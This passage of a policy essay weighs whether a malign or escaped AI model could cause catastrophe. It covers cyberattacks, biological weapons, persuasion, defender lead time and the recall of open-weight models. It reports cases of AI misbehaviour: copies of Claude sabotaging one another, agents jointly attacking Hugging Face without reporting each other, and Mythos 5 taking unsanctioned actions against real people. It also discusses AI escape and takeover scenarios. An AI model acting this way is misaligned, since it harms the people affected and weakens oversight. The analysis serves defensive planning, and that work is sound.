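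AI could increase the total damage from attacks without making any single attack worse than NotPetya. Suppose that, without AI, one attack of that size happens every ten years, for an average loss of $1 billion a year. If a widely copied model enabled 20 criminal gangs to carry out such attacks, and each gang had a 10 per cent chance of doing so each year, the average loss would rise to $20 billion a year.

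These numbers are invented, and the chance of 10 per cent may well be too high. Most criminals want money, and NotPetya's victims could not get their data back by paying. A gang that can take over a company's network would usually rather extort the company than destroy its data for nothing. A state at war would not have this preference, and a malign model might not either.

### Help with biological weapons

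One copy of a model could contribute to great harm by helping people who want to release a pathogen, even though it cannot do the lab work itself. As in Bostrom's bio-doom scenario, a single release could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

The best evidence comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial gave 153 people with very little laboratory experience tasks that resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. They worked separately in a real laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Half could use the internet but no AI, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests.

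The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. In the AI group, 4 of 77 did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 of 76 in the internet group (6.6 per cent). AI made no measurable difference, but nine successes in total are too few to estimate its effect precisely. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio between the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI might have cut the chance of success by about three-quarters or more than doubled it.

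Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to succeed. At the success rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. They pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI makes success at a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (range 0.74 to 2.62). They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the main result. The AI group also got further through nearly every stage of the work, which suggests a small benefit.

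The trial left out some of the hardest parts of making a weapon: obtaining materials, setting up a laboratory and combining the separate tasks into one project. Someone who completed every task would still have been far from having a usable weapon.

On the other hand, the trial used models from mid-2025. Joe Torres, one of the trial's authors, says in Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* that the models often quickly gave answers that “looked plausible but were wrong”. SecureBio and RAND analysed the participants' conversations and also found that incorrect advice was common, according to Homeland Security Newswire's *Our Picks*. Newer models might give better advice, whereas they wouldn't help much if people had failed only because they lacked hands-on skill.

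AI already helps novices much more on a computer than in a laboratory. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate on computer-based biology tasks as novices with only the internet. Hindustan Times reports that on a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, novices with AI scored 28 per cent, experts without it 22 per cent, and the latest models alone 55 to 61 per cent. The novices evidently didn't make full use of the models. An agent working alone would avoid this problem, but it would still need somebody to do the laboratory work.

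A group can have plenty of willing people and still fail. The Irish Times' *Artificial intelligence* (2026) reports that several specialists in biological risk point to Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released the nerve gas sarin on the Tokyo underground in 1995, killing 13 people and injuring thousands. Aum had money and trained scientists, but its attempts to use biological agents, including anthrax, are not known to have killed anybody. A model that could have explained why those attempts failed would have been more dangerous in Aum's hands than in a lone novice's.

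Biology also has specialised models that generate new genetic sequences. Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA* reports that researchers at Stanford University and the Arc Institute used such models to design complete virus genomes, 16 of which produced viruses that killed *E. coli* bacteria. These viruses infect only bacteria, and people had to build and test them. But the models are fairly small, so they would be much easier to copy and run than a frontier chatbot.

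### Persuading people

A malign model might not need to break into anything if it could talk people into helping it. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with several kinds of human persuader in 18,978 text conversations. People rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation. AI changed their ratings 4.6 points more than elite debaters did and 5.9 points more than professional canvassers did.

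In another experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a conversation about something unrelated, canvassers from a firm that used to raise money for the charity increased the average donation by 6.6 pence, and AI increased it by 21.3 pence.

The effects mostly wore off. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted the participants again after a median of 10 months, AI's effect on political attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. About four and a half months after the charity experiment, neither AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation. The fading matters less if the model only needs somebody to act once, for example by sending money or revealing a password, but the experiments didn't test requests like these.

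AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it could write. Its replies averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, it only tied with debaters who had received extra coaching. The total number of factual claims in a conversation also predicted its effect better than the number of accurate ones, so a model might lose little by making things up.

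Slow hardware would remove this advantage. At the speed Anthropic measured on its television boxes, a 294-word reply would take about 17 minutes. A botnet of two million boxes could produce enough text for a million such conversations in about half a day, but few people would wait long enough to finish one. A model on good chips could reply quickly, but it would still have to find people willing to talk, whereas the participants in these experiments had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it.

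### Do copies act as one?

The damage that many copies could do depends partly on whether they work together. Copies with a shared task can complete large projects. Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how 16 copies of Claude wrote a 100,000-line program that translates source code into a form computers can run. The project cost about $20,000, and the program could build a working version of the Linux operating system's core.

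The agents that attacked Hugging Face also worked together, although nobody had told them to. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* explains that sharing methods on the message board made individual agents more capable, and that there is no evidence any of them tried to report or stop the others.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which three copies of the same Claude model worked on one piece of software. The researchers told each copy to rewrite it in a different programming language, and none knew at first that the others existed. The copies soon assumed that somebody was obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. They locked each other out of accounts, wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work, and disguised malicious code as another agent's.

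The researchers ran this experiment 120 times with each of several models. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 either ended with one copy forcing out the others or never reached a settlement. With Mythos 5, 98 per cent of runs ended in a truce, though sometimes only after one copy had locked the others out. In several runs, the copies held a contest to see which version of the software ran fastest, and the losers gave up their original instructions.

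Copies of a model with identical weights can have different goals, because a model's output also depends on its context, the instructions and other text it is given. When two copies of a chess program play each other, they run the same code, but one plays to win as White and the other as Black. Similarly, copies of a malign model that belong to rival gangs might attack each other's machines.

If somebody has trained a harmful goal into the weights, every copy will have it, but the copies can still come into conflict. For example, if each copy's goal is to keep itself running, two copies on a machine with enough memory for only one have opposing interests. A goal such as destroying as much data as possible would give them more reason to cooperate.

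Copies can also behave alike without communicating. When Anthropic started 30 agents at the same time on a project to build a game, 18 of them chose the same name for their branch of the code. A thousand escaped copies might therefore pick the same target at the same moment. They could overwhelm it, or they could get in one another's way, as happened in one run of another experiment, where agents sharing a computer system submitted 2.4 million jobs and the system accepted 117.

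Even successful cooperation doesn't necessarily make copies more efficient. Anthropic let 45 copies of Mythos Preview search for security flaws together, and they found 266 using 27 million tokens. Copies working separately found 21 using 6.5 million. But about half of the group's finds were in parts of the code where the separate copies had not been told to look. In the parts that both searched, they used a similar number of tokens per flaw.

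The attack on Hugging Face and the experiment with conflicting tasks involved different companies' models, so the difference in instructions may not fully explain the different outcomes. Still, relying on copies to fight each other would be unwise. The agents at OpenAI all faced the same obstacle, as copies released by one person probably would, and Mythos 5 nearly always found a way out of the conflict.

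Cooperating copies might also improve AI. Bengio argues that many copies of a model as good as the best human AI researchers might within months produce systems far more capable than people. He imagines this happening inside a single company. Copies of an escaped model could serve as the researchers, but they would lack the company's chips. They could retrain a small model on a rented cluster, though building a more capable successor would probably require control of an AI company's data centres.

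### The marginal-risk test

A model that explains how to make a poison does little extra harm if the same explanation is in every public library. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and colleagues argued that people should judge an open-weight model by its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond that of closed models or existing tools such as web search.

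The test from Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues has six steps. An analyst first describes a specific threat, including who would carry it out and how. The analyst then estimates the risk without the model and lists the existing defences. The last three steps are to look for evidence that the model adds to the risk, consider how easily people could defend against the added risk, and state the remaining uncertainties and assumptions. When the researchers applied this test to earlier studies of misuse, they found too little evidence to say how much risk open models added.

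The biology trial comes close to measuring marginal risk directly, because the comparison group had the internet. Choosing the comparison requires some care, because people who call information "available" often forget how much work it takes to put it together. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* describes an early argument that chatbots couldn't give dangerous people anything they couldn't already find with a search engine. Jasper Götting of SecureBio replies that getting a complete answer is very different from looking for the pieces and probably failing to find them all.

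Measuring the effect of each attempt can also understate the marginal risk, because AI makes attempts cheaper. The canvassers in the persuasion experiments received £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation. A model that persuaded no better than they did could still have a much larger total effect if each conversation cost a few pence.

A more serious difficulty is that each model in a long series could add only a little risk while the total became large. Suppose each new model makes a certain attack 10 per cent more likely than the previous one did. Every developer can truthfully say that its model adds only a little, but after ten models the attack is 2.6 times as likely as at the start, and after twenty it is 6.7 times as likely.

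Developers compare their new models with other developers' models. Reflection ran a trial to see whether its model Beam helped novices more than Kimi K3 did in planning how to reconstruct a dangerous virus (*Beam Model Technical Report*, 2026). It concluded that neither model gave material help, but acknowledged that the sample was small and that one participant's result was an outlier. Nobody tested the plans in a laboratory. Even a perfect comparison would show only what Beam adds to a world that already has Kimi K3.

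If two equally dangerous models are both public, neither adds much marginal risk, because anyone who lost access to one could use the other. Yet together they may create all of the danger. If their developers release them at the same time, each can cite the other's model to argue that its own does no harm.

The test is still useful to a developer deciding whether to publish a model, who needs to know what difference that decision will make. But a government deciding how well to protect hospitals needs to know the total risk. Researchers could measure it by using the same comparison group year after year, such as people with the internet and no AI, as Hong and colleagues did.

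### Which scales of harm have evidence

There is direct evidence that people using AI agents can steal data from hundreds of companies through one supplier. These agents had human help, but the cases still suggest that a copyable model of similar skill could add to ordinary crime. With enough copies and unprotected victims, losses in the billions of dollars seem plausible.

One attack, NotPetya, has also caused $10 billion in losses, but without AI. Tests on simulated networks suggest that the most capable models have much of the skill needed for such an attack. No published test shows that they can carry one out against active defenders, so an AI-run NotPetya is still an extrapolation, though a modest one. The evidence is weak for losses of hundreds of billions, which would require many such attacks, or one that spread much further and did damage that took much longer to repair.

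Mass death from a biological weapon is even further from anything on record. Homeland Security Newswire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* finds no public evidence that an AI agent has started a biological weapons project or obtained materials for one. According to Enikos' *New York Times*, a Greek summary of that newspaper's analysis, Stanford synthetic biologist Drew Endy thinks chatbots have had a fairly limited effect on the risk so far. He thinks this could change as models designed for biology improve.

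The largest harms have the least direct evidence, but existing tests are too small or too old to rule them out. A laboratory trial with current models and several hundred more participants could narrow the range of estimates considerably. Reflection says it has begun laboratory trials for its more capable models.

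## Whether other AI systems would stop it

NotPetya spread partly through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched three months earlier. A capable AI system could have helped the victims by finding their unpatched machines and installing the patch. Premise 4 holds that other AI systems and human defenders won't stop a malign model in time. Whether that is true depends a lot on how much of this neglected work gets done.

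### The case for good AI

Yann LeCun, a computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, argues that "good AI" will take down a rogue system, much as the police deal with criminals. In a 2024 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, he said that a system built to deceive people would first have to get past their own AI assistants, which he expected to be at least as smart.

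Defenders have large advantages. Two million hijacked television boxes have about as much computing power as 40 data-centre chips, while a frontier developer trains its models on at least 10,000 such chips. Defenders can also work in the open. In *AI Offense Defense Balance in a Multipolar World*, otto.barten and Martin (2025) doubt that good AI would reliably win, but accept that a defensive system could have legal access to money, staff and the authorities' cooperation. For example, it could ask a software company for its source code, which a malign model would have to steal or do without.

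In 2019 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano made the argument from resources more exact with what he called the strategy-stealing assumption. Under this assumption, well-behaved systems can copy any plan a misaligned AI has for gaining influence and follow it on behalf of people. If they start with 99 per cent of the resources, they should end up with about 99 per cent of the influence. Christiano also discussed ways this could fail. The assumption is about shares of influence, so it offers little protection against an attacker that only wants to destroy things, for example by starting a pandemic, because copying the attacker's strategy would not undo the harm.

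In a 2023 essay, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, proposed "d/acc", or defensive acceleration, which means deliberately speeding up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as secure software, air filters and vaccines. In 2025 he objected that in *AI 2027*, a scenario where a misaligned AI kills nearly everyone, the attacker's abilities grow enormously while everyone else's defences hardly change.

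Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, has argued that people could get safe results from a group of AI systems even if they couldn't trust any one of them. Developers would give the systems different training, information and tasks, and have some check the work of others. Suppose five systems check a piece of software, and each has a 20 per cent chance of ignoring malicious code hidden in it. All five will ignore the code about 0.03 per cent of the time if they are independent, but 20 per cent of the time if they are copies that always react alike.

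None of the agents in the July attack on Hugging Face is known to have reported the others, which is a bad sign for the hope that AI systems will check one another by default. But most of the agents ran on the same research model, and Drexler would have predicted trouble from such a group. The attack doesn't test the diverse group he recommends.

A company can easily end up without that diversity. If a bank's defensive AI is built on the same model as the attacker, it may share the attacker's flaw. An input that makes one copy overlook an intrusion will probably work at every bank that uses the model. Switching to another developer's model may help less than the bank expects, because the errors of models from different companies are also correlated.

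Having many AI systems favours defenders only if most of them are well behaved. The AI safety writer Holden Karnofsky argues on his blog, Cold Takes, that AI systems with no more than human ability could come to outnumber people and command more resources, so they would have the advantage if they coordinated against us. His scenario involves many hostile systems rather than one malign model among many good ones, but a hidden flaw in a popular model could turn a world with one malign model into the one he describes.

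### Byrnes's argument

Byrnes (2022) argues in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* that defenders would fail in many scenarios even with powerful AI systems on their side. An AGI (artificial general intelligence) is a system that can do roughly any intellectual work a person can.

His argument starts from the offence-defence balance, which is the effort needed to cause a harm compared with the effort needed to prevent it. Many harms are much easier to cause than to prevent. An attacker can choose the time and the target, while defenders have to cover every target all the time. Suppose a thousand hospitals each have a 99 per cent chance of withstanding a campaign of attacks, independently of one another. The chance that all of them do is about 0.004 per cent.

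This calculation is less alarming than it sounds, because on average only ten of the 1,000 hospitals would be paralysed. That would be a disaster for their patients, but the other 990 would still work. The attacker's freedom to choose matters much more if a single success is enough to cause widespread harm, as it might be with a pathogen that spreads from person to person.

To stop a fast attack, a defensive AI may have to disconnect machines or change their settings without waiting for permission, and Byrnes doubts that people would trust good AGIs enough to allow this. Owners have sensible reasons to refuse. CrowdStrike's software had deep access to its customers' machines so that it could protect them, and that access allowed one bad file to crash 8.5 million of them. Mythos 5, a close relative of the model that Anthropic offers to defenders, took unsanctioned actions against real people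 and organisations in 21 per cent of its runs at AISI. But if a person has to approve every action, the defence may be too slow to stop a fast attack.

Defenders also have to obey laws that a malign model can ignore. otto.barten and Martin consider how this would limit different kinds of defensive AI. A private security company's AI can protect the company's clients, but may have few legal options on anyone else's servers. A police AI can act only after somebody breaks the law, and only in its own country. An army's AI can act abroad, but doing so risks starting a war.

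The limits on trust and legal powers can loosen in an emergency. In April 2021, a US court allowed the FBI to delete hackers' back doors from hundreds of private mail servers without asking the owners first. The exception was narrow, since the FBI left the underlying flaw unpatched, but courts could grant broader ones. However, they would probably do so after an attack had begun, and premise 4 is about stopping the damage in time.

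Byrnes adds that defenders have limited resources, and he doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He considers only extreme options feasible: forcibly preventing anyone from building an AGI, building a friendly AGI that won't let people correct it, or setting up a massive defence system.

His conclusion is about AGIs that nobody controls, and it is much less convincing for a model that can only break into badly maintained networks. Against such a model, his argument fails if defenders keep the losses small, even if they don't win every time. How well they can do this varies greatly between software, people and bodies.

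### Software, people and bodies

Defenders can repair software, often within days, and a repair that works on one machine works on every identical machine. Trust and law also matter less here, because a company doesn't need permission to fix its own network.

But AI models have also become very good at attacking computer networks. AISI and the security company SpecterOps built a simulated company network called Zero Energy, which was much better protected than AISI's earlier ones. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of the network's research section in every run they completed, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. A typical run with GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. The network's machines had automatic protection, but no human or AI defenders responded to the intrusion, and a misconfigured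 router made the task easier than AISI had intended. Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against treating the test as evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

At $168, a defender could also afford to run the same attack against its own network every week and repair what it finds. This is close to what LeCun has in mind. Somebody would have to do the repairs, and the developer would have to let defenders use the model without its usual safeguards, which blocked Hugging Face when it needed help in July.

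Cheap household devices are a worse case, since many of them never get a patch.

Defenders can limit what a successful lie achieves, even though they can't make people immune to persuasion. A bank that confirms every large transfer through a second channel is protected even if a fraudster has fooled its customer. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes how Claude Mythos Preview helped a bank stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after someone took over a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. LeCun's personal assistants could do similar work if people are willing to let an AI read their messages.

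Human bodies are the hardest to protect. In January 2020, Moderna finalized the design of its COVID-19 vaccine within days of the virus's genetic sequence being published. People outside the trials first received it in December, and most of the American public had to wait until the following spring. Nearly all the delay came from trials and manufacturing, so AI could save little time by speeding up the design. Buterin's air filters work against pathogens that nobody has identified yet, but installing them in most of the world's buildings would take many years, so they would have to be in place before an outbreak.

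| | How quickly can defenders remove the weakness? | Can one success do great harm? | Do trust and law slow the defence? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maintained software | In days to months | Yes, at a shared supplier | Little, on their own systems |
| Abandoned devices | Often never | Rarely | Yes, because the devices belong to others |
| Fraud and persuasion | Never, but checks limit the harm | Rarely | Somewhat, because assistants need private data |
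| Engineered pathogens | In months at best | Yes | Yes, especially for new vaccines |

A good defence in three of these areas doesn't make up for a bad one in the fourth. If three independent layers of protection each stop 80 per cent of attempts at the same attack, only 0.8 per cent get through. otto.barten and Martin point out that this layering can fail if an attacker can win outright in a single area. Suppose defenders have a 99 per cent chance of stopping an attack in one area, 95 per cent in another and 80 per cent in a third. An attacker that tries all three has a 25 per cent chance of succeeding at least once, and most of that chance comes from the weakest area.

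### When both sides invest more

The balance between attackers and defenders may change once both use much more AI. In the 2019 paper *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe modelled ground invasions and attacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, growing investment by both sides favours the attacker at first and the defender later, a pattern they call offensive-then-defensive scaling.

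A simplified calculation shows why this can happen with software. Suppose a program has ten flaws, and the attacker and the defender each have the same independent chance *p* of finding any one of them. The defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attack succeeds if the attacker finds at least one flaw that the defender missed, which has a probability of

1 − (1 − *p*(1 − *p*))^10.

If both sides invest little and *p* is 1 per cent, the attacker succeeds 9 per cent of the time, because it rarely finds anything. When *p* is 50 per cent, it succeeds 94 per cent of the time. When *p* is 99 per cent, its success rate falls back to 9 per cent, because the defender has fixed nearly everything there was to find.

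The second half of this pattern depends on how many flaws the defender repairs. If it fixes only half the flaws it finds, the attacker's chance keeps rising with *p* and reaches 99.9 per cent when *p* is 99 per cent, so better tools for finding flaws only increase the danger.

The calculation also assumes that the two sides search independently, which they don't if they use the same model. Linus Torvalds, the creator of Linux, complained in May 2026 that the kernel's private security mailing list had become "almost entirely unmanageable". According to Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era*, researchers were using the same AI tools and reporting the same flaws. This overlap helps defenders, although shared behaviour makes failures worse elsewhere. If an attacker's copy of a model tends to find the same flaws as a defender's copy, a defender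 that searches first and fixes what it finds removes most of the flaws the attacker would find.

But code that one model has searched thoroughly may still contain many flaws that a better model can find. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser with Mythos Preview, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with Claude Opus 4.6. Defenders benefit from later scaling only if they keep using models at least as good as the attacker's.

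It is also unclear whether biology follows the same pattern. A program has a finite number of flaws, and fixing one removes it for good. Nobody has a complete list of the ways to harm a human body, and defenders couldn't block them one by one even if they had it.

### How long a lead defenders have

Defenders can search first only if they get the better model first. Their lead lasts from when a dangerous capability first appears in a model with restricted access until it appears in models anyone can copy.

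Epoch AI estimates that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026 on an index of general ability, up from its earlier estimate of three months. The gap may be a little longer in cybersecurity, where AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* puts it at four to seven months, down from six to ten for most of 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which came out four months earlier. On simulated multi-step attacks, it kept up only with Opus 4.5, which came out nearly seven months earlier. AISI considers the simulations weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

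Barry's estimate in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* comes from testing the newer GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI. His measure differs from AISI's, so the two results don't show that closed models' lead has grown, but they give no reason to think it is still shrinking. AISI warns that its result doesn't predict whether open-weight models will soon repeat the large jumps made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found Kimi K3 significantly less capable than the most recent closed models.

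To see what a lead is worth, suppose a new closed model reveals a flaw in a million machines, and that owners patch half of the remaining vulnerable machines every two months. After *t* months, the number still exposed is

1,000,000 × (1/2)^(*t*/2).

A four-month lead leaves 25 per cent exposed, or 250,000 machines. The result is sensitive to how quickly owners install patches:

| Time to patch half of the remaining machines | Exposed after four months | Exposed after seven months |
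|---|---|---|
| One month | 62,500 | 7,800 |
| Two months | 250,000 | 88,000 |
| Three months | 397,000 | 198,000 |

These figures assume that a patch exists on the first day. If writing one takes three months of a four-month lead, owners have only one month to install it, and at the two-month rate, 707,000 machines are still exposed when the lead ends.

A worm may die out even if a quarter of a million machines remain exposed. In the earlier example, each copy produced 0.23 new copies a day and defenders removed 10 per cent of the copies a day. If copies find their targets by trying addresses at random, patching three-quarters of the machines cuts the number of vulnerable machines they find to a quarter. Each copy then produces about 0.06 new ones a day, which is less than the 10 per cent that defenders remove, so the population shrinks. Vaccination can end an epidemic without reaching everybody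 for the same reason. A worm that searches more efficiently would slow down less, and one that can exploit several different flaws would still be able to infect some of the patched machines.

A four-month lead protects against the public spread of an ability that defenders already have, but much less against a model that is stolen or escapes from a leading company. The research model behind most of the attack on Hugging Face was unreleased, so defenders elsewhere had no access to it. If it had escaped, it would have been more capable than the tools most of them could use.

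### What early access to Mythos Preview achieved

In April 2026, Anthropic gave about 50 organisations restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview so they could find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. It called the programme Project Glasswing and promised $100 million in usage credits.

Within weeks, the partners and Anthropic had found more than 10,000 flaws that they rated high or critical. Anthropic's May update gave no total for the flaws the partners had fixed. The best evidence therefore comes from Anthropic's separate work on open-source software, whose code anyone can read and which volunteers often maintain. *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (Coopersmith, 2026) shows that Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws to maintainers by 22 May, and that they had patched 97. By 2 November, the totals were 5,087 reports and 629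 patches (Anthropic, 2026).

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled, from 6 to 12 per cent. But the number without one grew from about 1,500 to about 4,460, because there were more than six new reports for every new patch. Anthropic notes that a patch counts once the maintainers release it, even if few people have installed it.

*After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), by the security company VulnCheck, gives an even lower figure of 217 flaws marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. Neither side explains the difference from 629. VulnCheck also traced 442 published flaws to Anthropic and found that attackers had exploited only two of them. The flaws may not be very useful to attackers, or maintainers may have fixed the useful ones in time. This finding is weak evidence about the thousands of flaws that Anthropic has not yet published.

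VulnCheck goes too far when it treats about 1,650 duplicates in the ledger as a sign that other people found and fixed the flaws while Anthropic's reports waited. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a flaw that Anthropic had already listed. The duplicates show that Anthropic's totals were inflated, which is a fair complaint, but they don't show that anyone else found the flaws first.

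The quality of the reports is also in dispute. Outside security firms confirmed 94 per cent of the findings they reviewed. But 19 of the first 34 reports analysed by Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, weren't vulnerabilities, according to Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). One project is a small sample, and Anthropic had begun to send some maintainers unchecked reports. Mythos also tends to overstate how serious a flaw is. It rated eight flaws as critical in an early batch of 27, and independent reviewers upheld only one of those ratings, according to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked* (2026). Maintainers who follow the model's ratings will therefore spend time on less serious flaws before more serious ones.

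Companies fixed their own code much faster than open-source maintainers did. In the three weeks after Anthropic released its Claude Security tool, customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a model available to any paying customer, to patch more than 2,100 flaws. That was over three times as many as open-source maintainers had patched by November. Anthropic explains that these companies were repairing software they controlled, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. For this kind of work, having staff who could fix the code seems to have mattered more than access to the most powerful model.

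Project Glasswing therefore gave defenders a lead in finding flaws but improved protection much less. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, *p* has risen quickly while repairs have lagged, which helps attackers. The work is still useful because every patch removes a flaw for good, and Anthropic has since started to put more of its effort into fixing flaws and installing patches. But the first seven months are weak evidence that good AI will win simply because defenders get it first.

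### Adapting before the lead runs out

Several researchers think society should plan to use the lead well instead of trying to make it permanent. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, argued in 2025 against relying on nonproliferation, meaning attempts to keep a dangerous capability out of most people's hands. The cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, so controls would have to become increasingly intrusive to keep working. She called the time before a capability spreads an "adaptation buffer". Once a frontier model shows a dangerous skill, governments and companies know roughly what is coming and can start to prepare.

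*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi et al., 2024) sorts possible preparations into those that avoid a harmful use of AI, those that defend against it and those that remedy its effects. For example, a law might deter an attack on a hospital's computers, better security might block it, and backups that work offline would let the hospital recover. The backups would help whether the cause was a person, a malign model or a faulty update, so they are worth having even for someone who is unsure about premises 1 to 3.

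In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor also favour resilience. They argue that a model often can't tell whether a request is harmful, because an email that tricks somebody may look exactly like an ordinary one, and that email filters and security on the recipient's computer are better places to stop the attack. They also expect AI to spread through society slowly enough for institutions to adjust. That was a reasonable guess for most uses, but attackers don't have to wait for institutions, and hospitals take much longer to replace their computers than the four to seven months that AISI measured.

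October 2026 gave some idea of what rapid adaptation looks like. OpenAI's researchers found a flaw in PHP, a programming language that runs a large part of the web, and other critical disclosures followed so quickly that people named the month "Black October". Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, cites reports of strained emergency responders and thinks this looks like the system working. That is optimistic, but defenders did find the PHP flaw, and more people and money went into repairs. The same events also showed that the defence is thin in places. Higgins, in *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, describes how businesses come to depend on software that a single person maintains, often without pay. Infosecurity Magazine reports that the security team of OpenSSL, which encrypts much of the internet's traffic, went from receiving about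 nine messages a month to about 70.

Seth Herd, an AI safety researcher who commented on otto.barten and Martin's essay, thinks defences like Buterin's would work against AGI but not against an AI that can plan and invent far better than any human. He calls them a stopgap that would gain months or years. Even that would help a lot against the models of 2026, which aren't superhuman planners.

A more immediate objection is that protection reaches small organisations last. In June, Anthropic extended Project Glasswing to about 150 more organisations, bringing the total to roughly 200. *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers will probably need access to the best tools. Anthropic also expected many other AI companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months.

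Anthropic chose partners whose software many others depend on, and it estimates that for most of these partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Small organisations can benefit without using Mythos themselves. A dentist who keeps appointments in an online service gets the provider's patch at the same time as everyone else, but if the appointments are on the dentist's own old server, someone has to install the patch there, and that may never happen.

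Suppose half of the million vulnerable machines belong to large organisations, which patch half of their still-exposed machines every month, and the rest belong to small organisations, which take six months to patch half of theirs. After four months, about 346,000 machines are still exposed, 91 per cent of them in small organisations. Lengthening the lead to six months would reduce the total to 258,000. Keeping the four-month lead but helping small organisations patch twice as fast would reduce it to 230,000, without requiring anyone to hold back a model.

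## Restricting and recalling models that people can copy

Patching protects the machines that a harmful model might attack, but developers and governments can also limit who gets the model or recall it. A recall is an attempt to withdraw a model after release and stop people from using the copies they already have. The developer of a closed model can usually do this by switching the model off, since it runs on hardware that the developer or a business partner controls, but the developer of an open-weight model needs the cooperation of everyone who has downloaded it.

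### A recall of 100,000 copies

Suppose a developer publishes a one-terabyte model, and people download it 100,000 times. Three months later, researchers find that after some cheap retraining, the model gives good advice on making a dangerous pathogen. The developer regrets publishing the model, and governments want every copy deleted.

Suppose also that each download left exactly one copy. Real download counts are a less reliable guide to the number of copies, because automated systems download the same file repeatedly and nobody counts the copies people share privately.

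The site that hosts the file can remove it within the hour. That stops new downloads from the site and disables software that fetches the weights each time it starts, but it doesn't affect copies that people have already downloaded. The site's staff also have to look for modified and compressed versions that users have uploaded under other names, and people can still share the file elsewhere.

The developer may not be able to withdraw the licence. Many open-weight models come with Apache 2.0, a standard open-source licence whose copyright permission is "perpetual" and "irrevocable" for anyone who keeps to its terms. Some developers write their own licences, which they can end if a user breaks the rules. Ending the licence may make a company with a legal department delete its copy, but it is unlikely to stop someone who wants to make a pathogen.

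Cloud providers can drop the model from their catalogues and close the accounts of customers who offer it to the public. They can also search for the file by its hash, a short string computed from the file's contents. But this search misses copies in which even one weight has been changed, as well as copies in encrypted storage. A provider could catch more copies by inspecting what its customers run, though many customers would object, including those who have never used the model.

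A government that controls large chip clusters can stop anyone from offering the model to millions of users or using it to train a successor at scale, but it will miss somebody who runs one copy on a few chips. Barnett therefore thinks that containing a dangerous model would require monitoring even small clusters, which may be prohibitively difficult. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) grades measures by how ready the technology is and gives the monitoring of consumer hardware its lowest grade, meaning that not even a working prototype exists.

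Prosecutors can charge people for keeping the model only if the police can identify them and keeping it is a crime in their country. The threat of prison would persuade many ordinary users to delete it. But prosecuting someone after an attack is too late if a single release of a pathogen is enough to cause a catastrophe.

Here is how the recall might go if everything went remarkably well:

| Step | Copies deleted or disabled | Copies left |
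|---|---|---|
| Hosting sites remove the file | 5,000 | 95,000 |
| The developer ends licences where it can and asks everyone to delete the model | 65,000 | 30,000 |
| Cloud providers search their systems | 18,000 | 12,000 |
| Governments inspect large clusters | 1,000 | 11,000 |
| Prosecutors threaten to bring charges | 10,000 | 1,000 |

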